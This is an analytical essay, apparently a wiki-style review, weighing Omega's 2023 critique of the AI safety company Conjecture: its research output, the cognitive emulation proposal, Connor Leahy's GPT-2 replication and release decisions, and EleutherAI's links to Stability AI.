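The commenter wanted to know more about the policy, the growth and the balance between profit and altruism (points 8 to 10), and thought Omega should have spent all its research time on these three points and then discussed them with Conjecture. The commenter considered the other points either unsupported or too minor to deserve so much space, and thought none of the recommendations followed from the evidence.

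The summary is unfair to Omega in places. Omega complained that Conjecture's researchers seemed to select favourable evidence, which is worse than publishing unfinished work. Its objection to Leahy's past was that EleutherAI had helped bring about Stability AI, which the fifth point doesn't mention. Most importantly, the list leaves out the allegation that Conjecture told investors one thing and effective altruists another, part of what Omega considered its most serious charge. The commenter may have omitted it for lack of evidence, but someone who read only the twelve points would think the critique much milder than it was.

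The commenter chose three points that outsiders could investigate without confidential sources. Conjecture had published its infohazard policy, its staff listed their jobs on LinkedIn, and anyone could ask the company how it planned to make money safely. None of the three required a judgment about Leahy's honesty, although his power to overturn the policy would matter more to someone who distrusted him.

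### How readers voted

The critique did much better on the EA Forum than on LessWrong. Commenters on both sites recorded the scores as they changed:

| Time of count | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours after publication, 12 June 2023 | | about 30 karma from 8 votes |
| Earlier comparison in the comments | 113 karma from 80 votes | 13 karma from 66 votes |
| Later comparison in the comments | 154 karma | 24 karma |
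| April 2024 | | 14 karma |

One EA Forum commenter suggested that LessWrong readers were defending one of their own, because Conjecture's public writing was closer to rationalist culture than that of almost any other AI safety organisation. Another added that Conjecture, like many rationalists, expected AGI soon and thought catastrophe likely, so criticism of the company could feel to those rationalists like criticism of them. A third doubted this because Conjecture was based in London and Leahy had said on a podcast that he did not get on with rationalist culture.

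The doubtful commenter suggested that the two communities might view criticism differently. Omega's post on Redwood had an even larger gap, with 338 karma on the EA Forum and 1 on LessWrong, but the comparison is weak because only 12 people had voted on the LessWrong copy, and Omega pointed out that it had posted that copy several weeks late. The theory about shared culture has somewhat better support, since Conjecture's own posts had been very popular on LessWrong. LessWrong readers also continued to see the original, harsher advice against working at Conjecture after Omega had softened it on the EA Forum, though this could only have affected later votes.

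The scores do not measure how many people approved of the post, because some votes count for more than others. The first eight votes on LessWrong were worth nearly four points each on average. A score of 13 from 66 votes could mean that voters were almost evenly divided, or that most approved but a few users whose votes count for more voted against it.

Even a count of individual voters would not show which claims readers believed, because the critique made dozens of claims about research, character, growth and money, and each reader had one vote for all of them. People also vote for reasons other than agreement. When an early commenter on LessWrong complained that readers were upvoting the post without explaining why, Omega suggested that some might favour criticism in general, want to see more discussion, or have reviewed the draft.

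Votes on the post were only loosely connected to opinions of it. On the EA Forum, JWS described most commenters as sceptical despite the post's high score. Linch, who left one of the warmest comments, later explained that it had praised Omega's approach to the critique, and that the post contained no particularly novel insights. A reader who replied to Omega's reflections had upvoted the post because they considered critiques healthy, but felt that it invaded people's privacy and that ordinary forum users could not judge the personal allegations. On LessWrong, the early commenter said they would side with Conjecture if forced to choose, but had not downvoted the post.

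Omega said it wished readers could agree or disagree with each claim separately. It invited them to post individual claims as comments for others to vote on, and offered to add a note to the post encouraging people to take part.

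## Whether the research was weak or only early

Outsiders can check Omega's judgment of Conjecture's research more easily than the rest of its critique, because the posts are public. Conjecture agreed that its early output had been weak, but the two sides disagreed about why. Omega thought much of the work was poorly done, while the company's defenders thought a young group trying long shots had not yet had time to succeed.

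### What Conjecture published in 2022

*Simulators*, an essay that janus posted in September 2022, is Conjecture's best-known publication. In it, janus called a language model such as GPT-3 a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. For example, if a user gives the model the start of a conversation between two physicists, the model writes both parts, but neither physicist is the model. On this view, asking what the model wants makes little sense, although a simulacrum may act as if it wanted something.

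The essay departed from older ideas about what a dangerous AI would be like. According to Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators*, a blog post for general readers, the first writers on alignment wrote before any AI system was worth aligning and had to guess how future ones would be motivated. They considered, among other possibilities, an agent that pursues a built-in goal without human intervention. A simulator is not such an agent, though it might produce one.

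Readers disagreed about how much the essay claimed. One commenter kept hearing it praised but thought its concrete statements and predictions did not hold up. The commenter granted that some larger picture might be helping people. Another thought such criticism confused simulating with emulating, since janus had not claimed that a model contains a detailed working copy of whatever it imitates.

The polytope lens post, also from September 2022, was about how to divide a neural network into parts that people can understand. Many networks consist of units that are either on or off for a given input. For all inputs that switch on the same units, the network computes a single linear function. The boundaries between these groups of inputs divide the space of possible activity into flat-sided regions, or polytopes. Most researchers look for concepts in directions within that space, and Conjecture's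 team proposed looking at the regions as well. When a reader asked whether the rescaling step in many networks would favour directions, the team agreed that this was reasonable. It added that polytopes amount to directions if all the boundaries pass through the origin, and that the lens matters only where a purely linear account fails.

Conjecture's researchers also studied the weights of language models, the numbers a model learns in training. The weights of one layer form a matrix *W*, and singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … In each term, v is a pattern of input that the layer responds to, u is the output it then produces, and σ is the strength of the response. The researchers used the model's vocabulary table to translate these patterns into words, and found that many of them corresponded to a recognisable group of related words.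 The method takes little computation because it needs only the weights, not sample text.

The last of the four main outputs, from December 2022, concerned sparse coding. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", so no neuron means anything on its own. Conjecture's team, led by Lee Sharkey, trained a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder to separate these combinations into individual features. It learns a long list of candidate features and approximates the first network's activity with as few of them as possible. The team recovered the right features from artificial data, where it already knew them, but got less clear results from a small language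 model.

### Omega's charges

Omega took *Simulators*, the polytope post and the infohazard policy as representative of Conjecture's first research programme because the company's leaders had been excited by them in the third quarter of 2022. It thought the policy was a fairly standard way of keeping projects separate, similar to what hedge funds do, and not evidence of research ability. It considered the other two texts exploratory, with unclear hypotheses and limited empirical evidence.

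Omega never assessed the work on singular values or sparse coding, which appeared in the last weeks of 2022, because of how it chose what to review. It mentioned both only in its description of the company. It therefore judged the whole programme on two research posts and a policy document, and left out the post that turned out to matter most to other researchers.

Omega also complained that Conjecture's staff did not state in their posts how strongly they believed each hypothesis. It said that in private conversation they often seemed very confident on weak evidence. It wanted each post to include a level of confidence and make clear whether a claim rested on a conceptual argument, a theoretical result or an experiment. It also suggested internal peer review and a checklist that machine-learning researchers use to make their results reproducible. This advice is sensible for any research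 group, and Conjecture could easily have followed most of it.

The charge of selective evidence is more serious, but Omega did much less to support it. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* says that Conjecture's evidence "appears to be cherry picked", but gives no example of a result the researchers left out or a test they avoided. Readers can't check the charge without knowing which experiment it refers to.

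Conjecture had written in its retrospective that it "overinvested in legibility and polish" in its posts, but Omega found many of those posts difficult to understand and evaluate. Both may be right, since a carefully written essay can still leave its main hypothesis vague.

Marius, probably the alignment researcher Marius Hobbhahn, thought Omega was unfair to measure Conjecture's posts against workshop and conference papers. Conjecture had labelled most of the posts preliminary and had never meant them as conference papers. He also thought publishing unfinished work was good for the field because others can criticise it sooner.

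A reader who was considering a career in AI safety objected to the standard itself. This reader shared the pessimism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about alignment, and thought that advice to hire experienced machine-learning researchers or aim for conference papers missed the hard part of the problem. The reader called Conjecture "hopelessly confused and doomed to fail", but thought its research compared well with that of most other organisations, which the reader also expected to fail.

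A forum post need not look like a paper, as Marius said, but it should still have a clear hypothesis and a fair account of the evidence. Omega's more specific complaints were about these. Omega accepted that exploratory work can begin as something like an opinion piece, as long as its authors eventually test their ideas.

### A claim that janus denied making

Omega gave one example of overconfidence in Conjecture's published work. It said that *Simulators* ended with speculative beliefs stated fairly confidently, such as that an AI system adopting the persona of a superintelligent AI would be superintelligent.

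A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, apparently janus, called this a confabulation. The commenter said that the essay does not end that way or make any such claim, and could not see how even a misreading of the closing pages could have produced it. The commenter also turned Omega's accusations back on the critique, saying that it had a poor signal-to-noise ratio and obviously cherry-picked evidence, and asked whether Omega had used AI to write parts of it.

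Omega could have settled the matter by quoting the passage, but the original critique included no quotation and the revised version of 16 June kept the sentence without adding one. Unless someone can point to the passage, the example does not count as evidence. It was the only one Omega gave, so without it the charge that Conjecture's authors overstated their confidence rests mostly on private conversations.

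Despite the quarrel, Omega was glad that janus had written the essay. Omega thought it was helpful, especially to newcomers, but not very new, because most researchers working on language models already thought along similar lines. janus later gave a similar assessment in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, writing that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and that its contribution was to point them out to people who had not noticed them and to supply words for them. janus thought that people who found it controversial had mostly misunderstood it.

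Other readers valued it more highly. Someone Omega called Mishka considered it the most important conceptual breakthrough of 2022, particularly for clearing up confusion about what language models are. Marius thought that most experts had not worked out the details as carefully as janus had, and that writing down what a handful of people already know is a real contribution. But in its own retrospective, Conjecture acknowledged that experienced researchers with their own intuitions about such models had not found the framing helpful, and that the company had put too much into the essay. The essay seems to have been more a good explanation of known ideas than a discovery.

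### A mixed verdict from a former colleague

A LessWrong commenter who had known some of Conjecture's founders in the early days of EleutherAI considered Leahy a friend and did not find Omega's criticism of his character convincing. Even so, the commenter thought Conjecture's public research gave them little reason to recommend the company to others.

The commenter named only two posts that had reached the quality and novelty they expected from the team: the polytope post and one on circumventing interpretability, which was about how an AI system might defeat attempts to read its internal workings. The commenter did not include *Simulators*, and said its core ideas dated from 2021 or earlier, before Conjecture existed, and that a further year of work had not brought them to a sufficient technical standard.

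This comment carries more weight than most because the commenter had a personal reason to be kind and knew what the team could do. It supports Omega's view that the output was disappointing and needed more rigour, but not Omega's view of the polytope post, one of the two posts the commenter admired. The commenter wasn't sure why so little had met the standard, and suggested that the cause might be the secrecy rules, the ordinary troubles of a start-up, or just the difficulty of the research.

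### How much a run of misses proves

Marius's main defence of Conjecture was that the early output of a hits-based strategy normally looks poor. He argued that if critics punish groups for early failures, researchers will retreat to small, safe projects and alignment will become "academia 2.0".

Rohin, probably the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, asked how anyone would then decide what to fund, since anybody can claim to follow a hits-based strategy. He thought a defender of Conjecture should give reasons to expect a hit from this team, so that Omega could respond to them.

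Marius said he would judge a group by its process as well as its results, and that Conjecture had responded well to its disappointing start by moving to short projects of about two weeks each, writing up what it found, and dropping whatever did not look promising. He said that if someone asked him whether to give a team under Rohin $10 million, he would look at Rohin's past results but would mainly be betting on Rohin's ability to find good directions in future. Rohin agreed that such things matter, but said Marius should argue for them directly instead of objecting that Omega had looked at the results.

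To illustrate how far Marius's argument goes, suppose that a strong group has a 5 per cent chance of a hit on each project, a weak group has a 1 per cent chance, and each project succeeds or fails independently of the others. The strong group would then have about a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of getting no hits in twelve projects, and the weak group about an 89 per cent chance (0.99¹²).

The weak group is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely as the strong one to produce twelve misses. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely should now be about 62 per cent sure that the group was weak. To reach odds of ten to one, they would need 56 misses in a row, which would take a single team more than two years at one project a fortnight. Conjecture's first programme had lasted about eight months. Marius was right that the lack of a major success was little evidence about whether one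 would come.

Even if the evidence that Conjecture is bad is weak, a donor still needs some evidence that it is good. Omega thought it healthy to give promising researchers time to explore, but considered $10 million and a team of twenty a lot to support on speculation. It asked Marius when he would start to expect results, and he did not give a time. He replied that good research is hard, and that for people without a decade of experience, how they react to early failures matters more than whether they fail.

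The arithmetic also treats every project as either a hit or a miss, but a project that fails after a fair test of a clear hypothesis still helps other researchers avoid trying the same thing. Omega said it would have been excited by rigorous negative results of this kind but had generally not learned much from Conjecture's preliminary findings. A hits-based strategy explains why a group has no large success but does not excuse an unclear hypothesis, so Marius's defence does not answer that part of Omega's criticism.

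Conjecture's leaders had said that most of their work had not made meaningful progress on alignment, but that could also be true of careful work on a hard problem. They did not admit to a lack of rigour, and Omega pointed out that this was missing from their list of mistakes.

### The comparisons with Redwood and ARC

Omega's comparison with Redwood Research is the more informative of its two main comparisons, because the two organisations had similar funding and had both largely hired people without previous experience in machine-learning research. Omega preferred two of Redwood's papers to anything Conjecture had produced. In one, researchers traced the parts of a small language model that let it complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. The other introduced causal scrubbing, a way to test an explanation of how a network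 works. Researchers replace the activity that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then check whether the network still behaves the same way.

Omega found that Conjecture lacked tests like causal scrubbing, so the comparison is directly relevant to the charge about rigour. Marius partly agreed. He thought Conjecture's work on singular values and sparse coding was less influential than causal scrubbing or Anthropic's research on how simple networks represent many concepts with few neurons. He added that neither causal scrubbing nor the Anthropic research was done by about three people in two weeks.

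Omega did not see why two weeks should be the measure, since Conjecture's unsuccessful projects had also cost money. It thought the fair comparison was between everything Conjecture had spent and everything it had produced. If Redwood had done more impressive work on a similar budget, Omega said, then Marius and Omega agreed about which organisation was better. This is a good reply on value for money, but comparing whole budgets reveals less about the talent of the few people who did the work. If three people could influence others after two weeks, that would also be a reason to expect more from them.

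Omega's post also cited the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as a group that did similar exploratory work but made its assumptions clearer. Marius then used ARC to support his own side. He said a cynic could complain that ARC's theory team had produced only some nice ways of stating the problem, and he would defend ARC by pointing to its process. Omega thought ARC had done better than that. It found one ARC report, on the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, clearer and deeper than *Simulators*. It also admired ARC's method, in which one person proposes a solution and another looks for a case where it would fail. Even if Conjecture had copied this method, Omega would have preferred ARC, mainly because of the earlier work of ARC's founder, Paul Christiano.

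Omega and Marius disagreed about how much larger Conjecture's team was than ARC's. Omega said that ARC's theory team had three people, about a tenth as many as Conjecture, and that it would also have been disappointed in ARC if ARC had been ten times larger and had spent close to $10 million. Marius believed that only about eight people at Conjecture had worked on the public research, and not all of the time, so he put the difference at two to four times. If he was right, Omega had counted product and support staff as researchers. Their salaries still came out of the $10 million, so his correction improves the comparison of team sizes more than the comparison of spending.

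Omega had criticised the team for lacking a senior technical expert. A LessWrong user disputed this by naming Beren Millidge, who had worked on the singular value research. Millidge had recently left, but the user pointed out that his departure could not count against research published while he was there. Another user agreed, after looking at his LinkedIn page, that he seemed to be a technical expert. Omega had also asked Marius for examples of impressive work that Conjecture's key staff had done before joining, but neither Marius nor these users supplied any.

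### Cognitive emulation and its critics

By the time Omega published, Conjecture considered most of this research past work and wanted to be judged on cognitive emulation, its February 2023 proposal for systems that reason in human-like steps people can inspect. Omega compared the proposal to process-based supervision, in which people train an AI system by approving its reasoning steps instead of only its final answer.

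Both critics and defenders of the company doubted that this would work. Omega thought the project was incredibly ambitious and was sceptical that Conjecture could carry it out. Marius did not think it was the most effective thing the company could do. The former EleutherAI colleague suggested that outside experts review it, because Conjecture seemed to be trying to do cognitive science entirely in-house. Another user said Conjecture intended to stay close behind the leading AI companies, but the commenter who had reduced Omega's critique to twelve claims doubted that the method could yet make this possible.

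One technical difficulty is that if Conjecture built such a system partly from language models, the builders would not understand what happens inside those parts. The reader who was considering a career in AI safety had argued in a separate post that language models probably do not think as people do. If that is correct, a system could print a series of sensible, human-like steps without having reached its answer that way. The builders could read those steps, but the steps would not explain the system's behaviour, and the builders could not rely on them to predict its limits. Conjecture may have had an answer, but it would have been in the technical detail that the company withheld.

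Nathan Helm-Burger was the most enthusiastic supporter in the comments. He expected that within about three years the leading companies would have powerful AI that they could not trust enough to use freely. He thought they would then look for ways to break "the big black magic box into smaller more trustworthy pieces", and might take up Conjecture's research and finish it with their much larger resources. He thought Conjecture needed more staff and money. His argument is a reason for someone to work on cognitive emulation, but it is little evidence of how well Conjecture was doing it.

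Readers' requests for a research path and more detail were still unanswered when Omega recommended that Conjecture publish more. If Conjecture had a specific danger in mind, Omega suggested, it could show the details to a small group of trusted researchers instead. That was a reasonable compromise, and Conjecture's infohazard policy already gave trusted outsiders a say in what it published. Donors and applicants would have learned much more from a favourable report by two or three of them than they did from the public proposal.

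Without such a review, outsiders could not tell whether the secret research was promising. The project's later history is also hard to judge, because Conjecture seems never to have published a working cognitive emulation, or an experiment showing that a system built this way stays within predictable limits. Conjecture may have failed, or it may have succeeded at something it considered too dangerous to describe. Failure is more likely, since most ambitious research plans fail and a company with products to sell has good reasons to advertise a success.

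LessWrong users publish a yearly "Shallow review" of AI safety research, and the 2023 and 2024 editions both link to Omega's critique. The 2023 edition also links to the cognitive emulation proposal that Omega criticized. The links show that the compilers thought the critique worth reading, though they may not have agreed with it.

### What became of sparse coding

Sparse coding later proved the most successful of Conjecture's research topics. In June 2023, before sparse autoencoders became popular, Marius said that this work and the post on singular values had led several independent researchers he knew to change what they were working on. Omega accepted this as a point in the company's favour and asked whether those researchers had produced anything it should read.

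Over the following year or two, sparse autoencoders became one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability. Astral Codex Ten describes the early excitement, when researchers trained small networks to map the concepts in larger ones. In a deliberately simple system of 512 neurons, they found a combination of neurons that represented "God". Some hoped that a larger version of the method might solve alignment by tracing the parts of a network involved in moral reasoning, and tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2025 researchers could use ready-made lists of features for Google's Gemma models instead of training their own autoencoders.

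Doubts grew as people began to test whether the features were useful. A common test uses a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about a text, such as its topic, from a network's internal activity. If a sparse autoencoder has found the network's real concepts, a probe using its features might be expected to outperform one using the raw activity. Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025 that it generally did not. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated their test on eight text-classification datasets, and both kinds of probe scored 92.21.

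How researchers set up the comparison also affects the result. A probe can read the network's activity at the last word of a text or combine its activity across all the words. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that Kantamneni and colleagues saw a smaller advantage for sparse features once the probe on raw activity could also combine information across the text, so some of the apparent benefit had come from a weak baseline. The survey adds that favourable results in other studies are not necessarily wrong, because those studies used different classifiers, features and baselines.

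These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against sparse coding in general. An autoencoder quickly estimates which features are active, using the same learned formula for every input. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* also tested a slower method that searches for the best small set of features for each input separately, and it outperformed both the autoencoder and the probe trained on raw activity. However, the test used only familiar kinds of text, so it could not show whether any of the methods would recognise new combinations of familiar concepts. Classification is also only one possible use of these features. Someone trying to understand a network may value a readable list of concepts even if it detects nothing that a simpler probe would miss.

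Whether this counts as a hit for Conjecture depends partly on how these doubts are resolved, and the answer changes the earlier calculation considerably. In that example, the strong group has a 34 per cent chance of exactly one hit in twelve projects, and the weak group has an 11 per cent chance. One hit would therefore favour the strong group by about three to one, which is stronger evidence than twelve misses would have been against it. Conjecture would have to share the credit, because Anthropic had already set out the problem in its research and other people did most of the later work. By then Conjecture had turned to cognitive emulation, and Sharkey was among the interpretability researchers who left.

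## Connor Leahy's record as evidence of character

Although Sharkey and others had left, Leahy was still in charge of Conjecture when Omega published. Omega gave four grounds for doubting him. One, which came from confidential sources, was that he and the company had misrepresented themselves to investors and officials. The other three concerned his public actions: his copy of GPT-2, his changes of mind about releasing language models, and his part in founding EleutherAI, where Stability AI found many of its first staff.

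### Why a founder's character might matter more here

Omega thought that every young company depends on its founder's character, and that Conjecture especially depended on Leahy's because he dealt with governments and investors and controlled the secret projects.

Nathan Helm-Burger, who wanted Conjecture to have more staff and money, replied in the LessWrong comments on *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* that Leahy's incentives made his control of the secret projects safe. He argued that someone who understands that uncontrolled AGI could kill everyone, himself included, gains nothing by betraying the rest of the world. He trusted the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic for much the same reason.

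Conjecture did not share his trust in those three companies. The argument also covers only deliberate betrayal, while most of what Omega said about Leahy's public record was about haste and poor judgment.

### The GPT-2 replication

In June 2019 Leahy announced that he had replicated the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had not yet released. That version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns. He had built the whole training system himself, including the software that collected the text.

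Researchers often compare language models by their perplexity, which measures how badly a text surprises a model. The model reads the text one word at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the word that actually came *i*th, and the text has N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were picking at random from twenty words. Lower scores are better. In a footnote to its critique, Omega compared scores on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles. The last column below shows the reciprocal of the perplexity. This is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities the model gave to the correct words.

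| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 18.34 | 5.5% |
| OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 | 117 million | 29.41 | 3.4% |
| Best reported result before GPT-2 | | 39.14 | 2.6% |
| Leahy's model | 1.5 billion | 43.79 | 2.3% |

On these figures, Leahy's model did worse than an OpenAI model less than a tenth of its size.

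Leahy later published an account of what had gone wrong, which Omega quoted at length. His code for measuring performance was faulty, he had let training text mix with the text he used for testing, and he had "used metrics whose math I didn't understand". The sample texts he had shown people came from the model about halfway through its training. He also lacked some details of OpenAI's method, so his model could not have been identical to OpenAI's. He said he had got cold feet once he realised what he had, and had acted rashly.

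These mistakes may affect Omega's comparison as well as Leahy's original claim, because Leahy reported the 43.79 figure himself. Mixing training and test data usually makes a model look better than it is, because the model has already seen some of the answers, while testing a half-trained model makes it look worse. Faulty code could have either effect. For example, language models read text in fragments that are often shorter than a word, and perplexity depends on whether the code counts fragments or words. If a text averages 1.2 fragments per word, a model with a perplexity of 20 per fragment has a perplexity of about 36 per word (20 to the power 1.2). There is no evidence that Leahy made this mistake, but a small coding error like it could produce a gap as large as the ones in the table.

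Omega did not say whether Leahy obtained the 43.79 before or after he found his mistakes. If he obtained it before, Omega was relying on a number from code that it had just described as flawed. Otherwise, the comparison is probably sound, and Leahy himself supplied the evidence against his claim. Either way, Leahy had not shown that his model matched GPT-2, and he admitted this. In the footnote, Omega called the model a substantial accomplishment for an undergraduate but far from a replication, which seems fair.

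Omega was less fair in what it inferred about his character. It said that many people exaggerate their achievements as students and that it did not want to hold this against him unfairly, but it still saw "a general lack of thoughtfulness for making true and accurate claims". The episode is good evidence that Leahy was careless in 2019 but weak evidence that he was dishonest, because someone who wanted to deceive people would be unlikely to publish a list of his own errors. The LessWrong commenter who summarized the critique in twelve points wrote that Leahy had merely found a bug in his code, which is more favorable to Leahy than his own account.

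By 2023 the episode was four years old, so its importance depends on whether Leahy still behaved that way. Omega wrote that it had seen no sign of a dramatic change in his behaviour, but it gave no later example of him announcing a technical result that turned out to be wrong. The closest it came was a complaint, based mostly on private conversations, that Conjecture's staff in general were too confident about weak evidence.

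### Changing his mind about releasing models

In July 2019 Leahy published his training code, along with models about the size of two that OpenAI had already released. Omega thought publishing the code was hasty, because someone with plenty of computing power but little skill could have used it to train a stronger model. Leahy also planned to release his full-sized model, but conversations with OpenAI and with Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, helped persuade him to wait. He released it on 13 November 2019, a week after OpenAI released its own.

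By June 2021 Leahy, then at EleutherAI, was arguing that releasing large language models would help alignment because some safety research is possible only on a fully trained model. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that it said was, to its knowledge, the largest publicly available general-purpose model of its type. The group eventually wanted to match the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. In July 2022 Conjecture published an infohazard policy stricter than Omega would have recommended.

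A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* called this "a pretty poor criticism" and said it made them less willing to take the rest of the critique at face value. The commenter thought people should change their beliefs when the evidence changes. If critics treat a change of mind as a sign of bad character, public figures will learn to hide their doubts or defend positions they no longer hold.

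Omega agreed that changing one's mind in response to evidence is commendable. It objected that Leahy had gone from one confident extreme to the other, from a group that did all its research in the open to a company with one of the most restrictive secrecy policies in the field. It said he had done this without substantial new evidence and with little public explanation. Omega admitted that earlier drafts had made this point more clearly and promised to restore it, but its revision of 16 June did not change the passage on releasing models, so the critique itself still contained only the weaker form of the charge.

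Leahy's positions were more consistent than Omega suggested. EleutherAI mainly released models similar to ones that large companies had already built, while the infohazard policy was meant to stop new discoveries from leaking. A person could support sharing what the leading developers already have while withholding what they don't. Leahy followed that rule when he released his full-sized copy of GPT-2 after OpenAI had released the original. The release of GPT-NeoX-20B, which was much smaller than GPT-3, also fits. His original plan to release the GPT-2 copy before OpenAI released its model does not, but he dropped it after listening to objections.

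Leahy had also explained the secrecy publicly, comparing the policy to a seatbelt in an interview during Conjecture's first year. He said the company would keep new work private until it knew the work was safe, because it could not take back anything it had published. He expected Conjecture to publish most of its work, and perhaps nearly all of its interpretability research. That is far from total secrecy, though Conjecture later withheld most of the details of cognitive emulation.

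Some new evidence also appeared in March 2022, between the release of GPT-NeoX-20B and the publication of the policy, when DeepMind published a study known as Chinchilla. It found that developers could get much better models from the same amount of computation by training smaller networks on more text. If so, a small open model could be more dangerous than people had assumed. In its letter to Omega, Conjecture described the models in dispute as small and "pre-Chinchilla", which hints at this argument without stating it. Leahy had also talked about Chinchilla in the interview, but for a different reason. He had heard that DeepMind's safety staff wanted to keep the study secret and met resistance from colleagues who worked on capabilities. He wanted people at Conjecture to be able to raise such concerns without harming their careers.

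None of this proves that the evidence changed his mind. Omega offered two other interpretations of Leahy's strong views on these and other questions. He might, charitably, state his views more strongly than he holds them. Omega's more cynical interpretation was that he follows his incentives, favouring openness at EleutherAI, where it brought money and approval, and secrecy once he was working with more cautious people.

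The cynical interpretation fits part of the record, but Nat Friedman's investment in Conjecture is hard to reconcile with it. Omega itself pointed out in another comment that Friedman strongly advocated open source, which seemed at odds with the infohazard policy. If Leahy had simply wanted to please his investors, Friedman's investment would have been a reason to stay open. He may have cared more about what alignment researchers thought of him, but an explanation that allows a different audience each time is hard to disprove.

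Another commenter said that it is a fault to be inconsistent out of uncertainty without admitting the uncertainty, but had no idea whether Leahy had done that or had honestly changed his mind. It was reasonable to leave the question open. Omega never quoted Leahy's reasons for either position, so readers could not tell whether he had explained himself adequately.

The practical side of the charge is easier to accept. Omega believed that the policy had no legal force, so it advised people to treat it as a short-term stance. The commenter who had called the criticism poor, or someone who agreed with them, objected that organisations change course all the time, citing OpenAI's move from non-profit to for-profit and from open to closed. But if so, outsiders have even more reason not to rely on an internal policy, whatever they think of Leahy's character.

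### EleutherAI and Stability AI

Omega's most serious public charge was that Leahy had worsened race dynamics by founding EleutherAI, which then helped bring about Stability AI. Some steps in this argument have much better evidence than others:

| Step | Evidence Omega gave |
|---|---|
| Stability AI recruited from EleutherAI. | Its founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on EleutherAI's chat server and, as Omega understood it, hired much of his first team there. |
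| EleutherAI contributed to Stability AI's products. | Stability AI credited it with supporting the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion (August 2022) and the language model StableLM (April 2023). |
| Stability AI supported EleutherAI in return. | It provided much of EleutherAI's computing power and for a time employed its key staff. |
| Stability AI worsened the race. | Omega thought another company aiming at AGI was likely to do so. |
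| Leahy bears some of the blame. | He led EleutherAI and had received a private warning about it. |

Mostaque confirmed the close connection in February 2023, when he said that "Eleuther basically split into two", with the people who worked on capabilities going to Stability AI and those who worked on alignment going to Conjecture. His statement supports Omega's account of where Stability AI's staff came from. It also counts in Leahy's favour, because he went with the alignment half.

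Omega did not show that Stability AI made anyone else move faster. An extra competitor speeds up a race only if the others react to it, for example by releasing a product early or cutting back on safety tests. Omega gave no example of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic reacting to Stability AI in this way. It also said that, to its knowledge, Stability AI had not made many advances in algorithms, so its rivals probably had little to copy. Even if Stability AI increased the pressure, Mostaque might have found engineers elsewhere had EleutherAI never existed. Omega did not discuss how likely that was.

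Omega's concern about open release is stronger because it does not depend on how competitors behave. A company cannot recall a model it has published, which makes a later ban on dangerous research harder to enforce. People can also remove or ignore any restrictions, and Omega mentioned the use of Stable Diffusion to make deepfakes. Helm-Burger, Leahy's warmest defender in the comments, unintentionally gave this concern some support. He thought the most likely disaster would begin with amateurs or malicious people experimenting with dangerous open-source code, not with the heads of the big companies. On that view, EleutherAI's approach carried a real risk, though its own models were far too weak to cause such a disaster.

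Open models also had benefits, because outside researchers could examine the inside of EleutherAI's models but not of GPT-3. The ROME paper used one of these models, GPT-J, to study where a network stores a fact and how to change it. Jacob Steinhardt's academic group also used GPT-J widely. EleutherAI later worked with the non-profit FAR AI and academics in Boston and Toronto on the tuned lens, which translates a network's activity at each layer into the word it would predict at that point. Omega acknowledged all of this but thought that EleutherAI itself had produced little meaningful alignment research while Leahy led it. However, the group's stated plan was to give other people the models they needed, and it partly succeeded at that, so Omega's verdict that it had "mostly failed" at its safety goals is too harsh.

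The best evidence about Leahy's judgment is a private warning. Omega said that several people in AI safety, including Dan Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, had told Leahy and EleutherAI that an open-source collective would be hard to control. Readers could ask Hendrycks about this, which they could not do with Omega's anonymous sources. The warning was largely right. CoreWeave, which had given EleutherAI computing power, used EleutherAI's models to sell a text-generation service called GooseAI, and other members of the collective went to work on capabilities at Stability AI.

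Omega saw Leahy repeating the same pattern at Conjecture, expanding before he had research results and taking support from people whose interests differed from his. Omega guessed that EleutherAI had neglected safety partly to please its sponsors. This argument is more useful than the one about the race because it predicts what might go wrong next. But it rests on a single case, and the two organisations were quite different. EleutherAI was a loose group of volunteers, while Conjecture had employees, secrecy rules and an explicit focus on alignment. Omega noted that Leahy and Sid Black had founded Conjecture partly out of frustration with EleutherAI's lack of organisation, and it felt more positive about the company than about the early collective. Leahy seems to have learned something from the experience, though he may not have become more careful about sponsors.

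By June 2023 EleutherAI had its own non-profit, which employed its staff directly and had both Leahy and Mostaque on its board. Mostaque resigned as chief executive of Stability AI in March 2024. The company still makes tools for generating images and other media, but it never became a leading developer of general-purpose AI. Omega could not have known this in 2023, but its fear of another serious competitor in the race to AGI now looks exaggerated. Its worry that nobody can recall a model once it is released still applies to everything Stability AI put out.

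### How readers weighed the evidence about character

Oli, the commenter who valued the discussion of character but disagreed with the critique as a whole, was probably Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone. He also disagreed strongly with Omega's post on Redwood and thought something was off about the general approach, but he offered to help with future posts. He did not say which incidents he found persuasive. His comment therefore supports investigating the people who run AI safety organisations, but it gives little reason to accept Omega's conclusions about Leahy.

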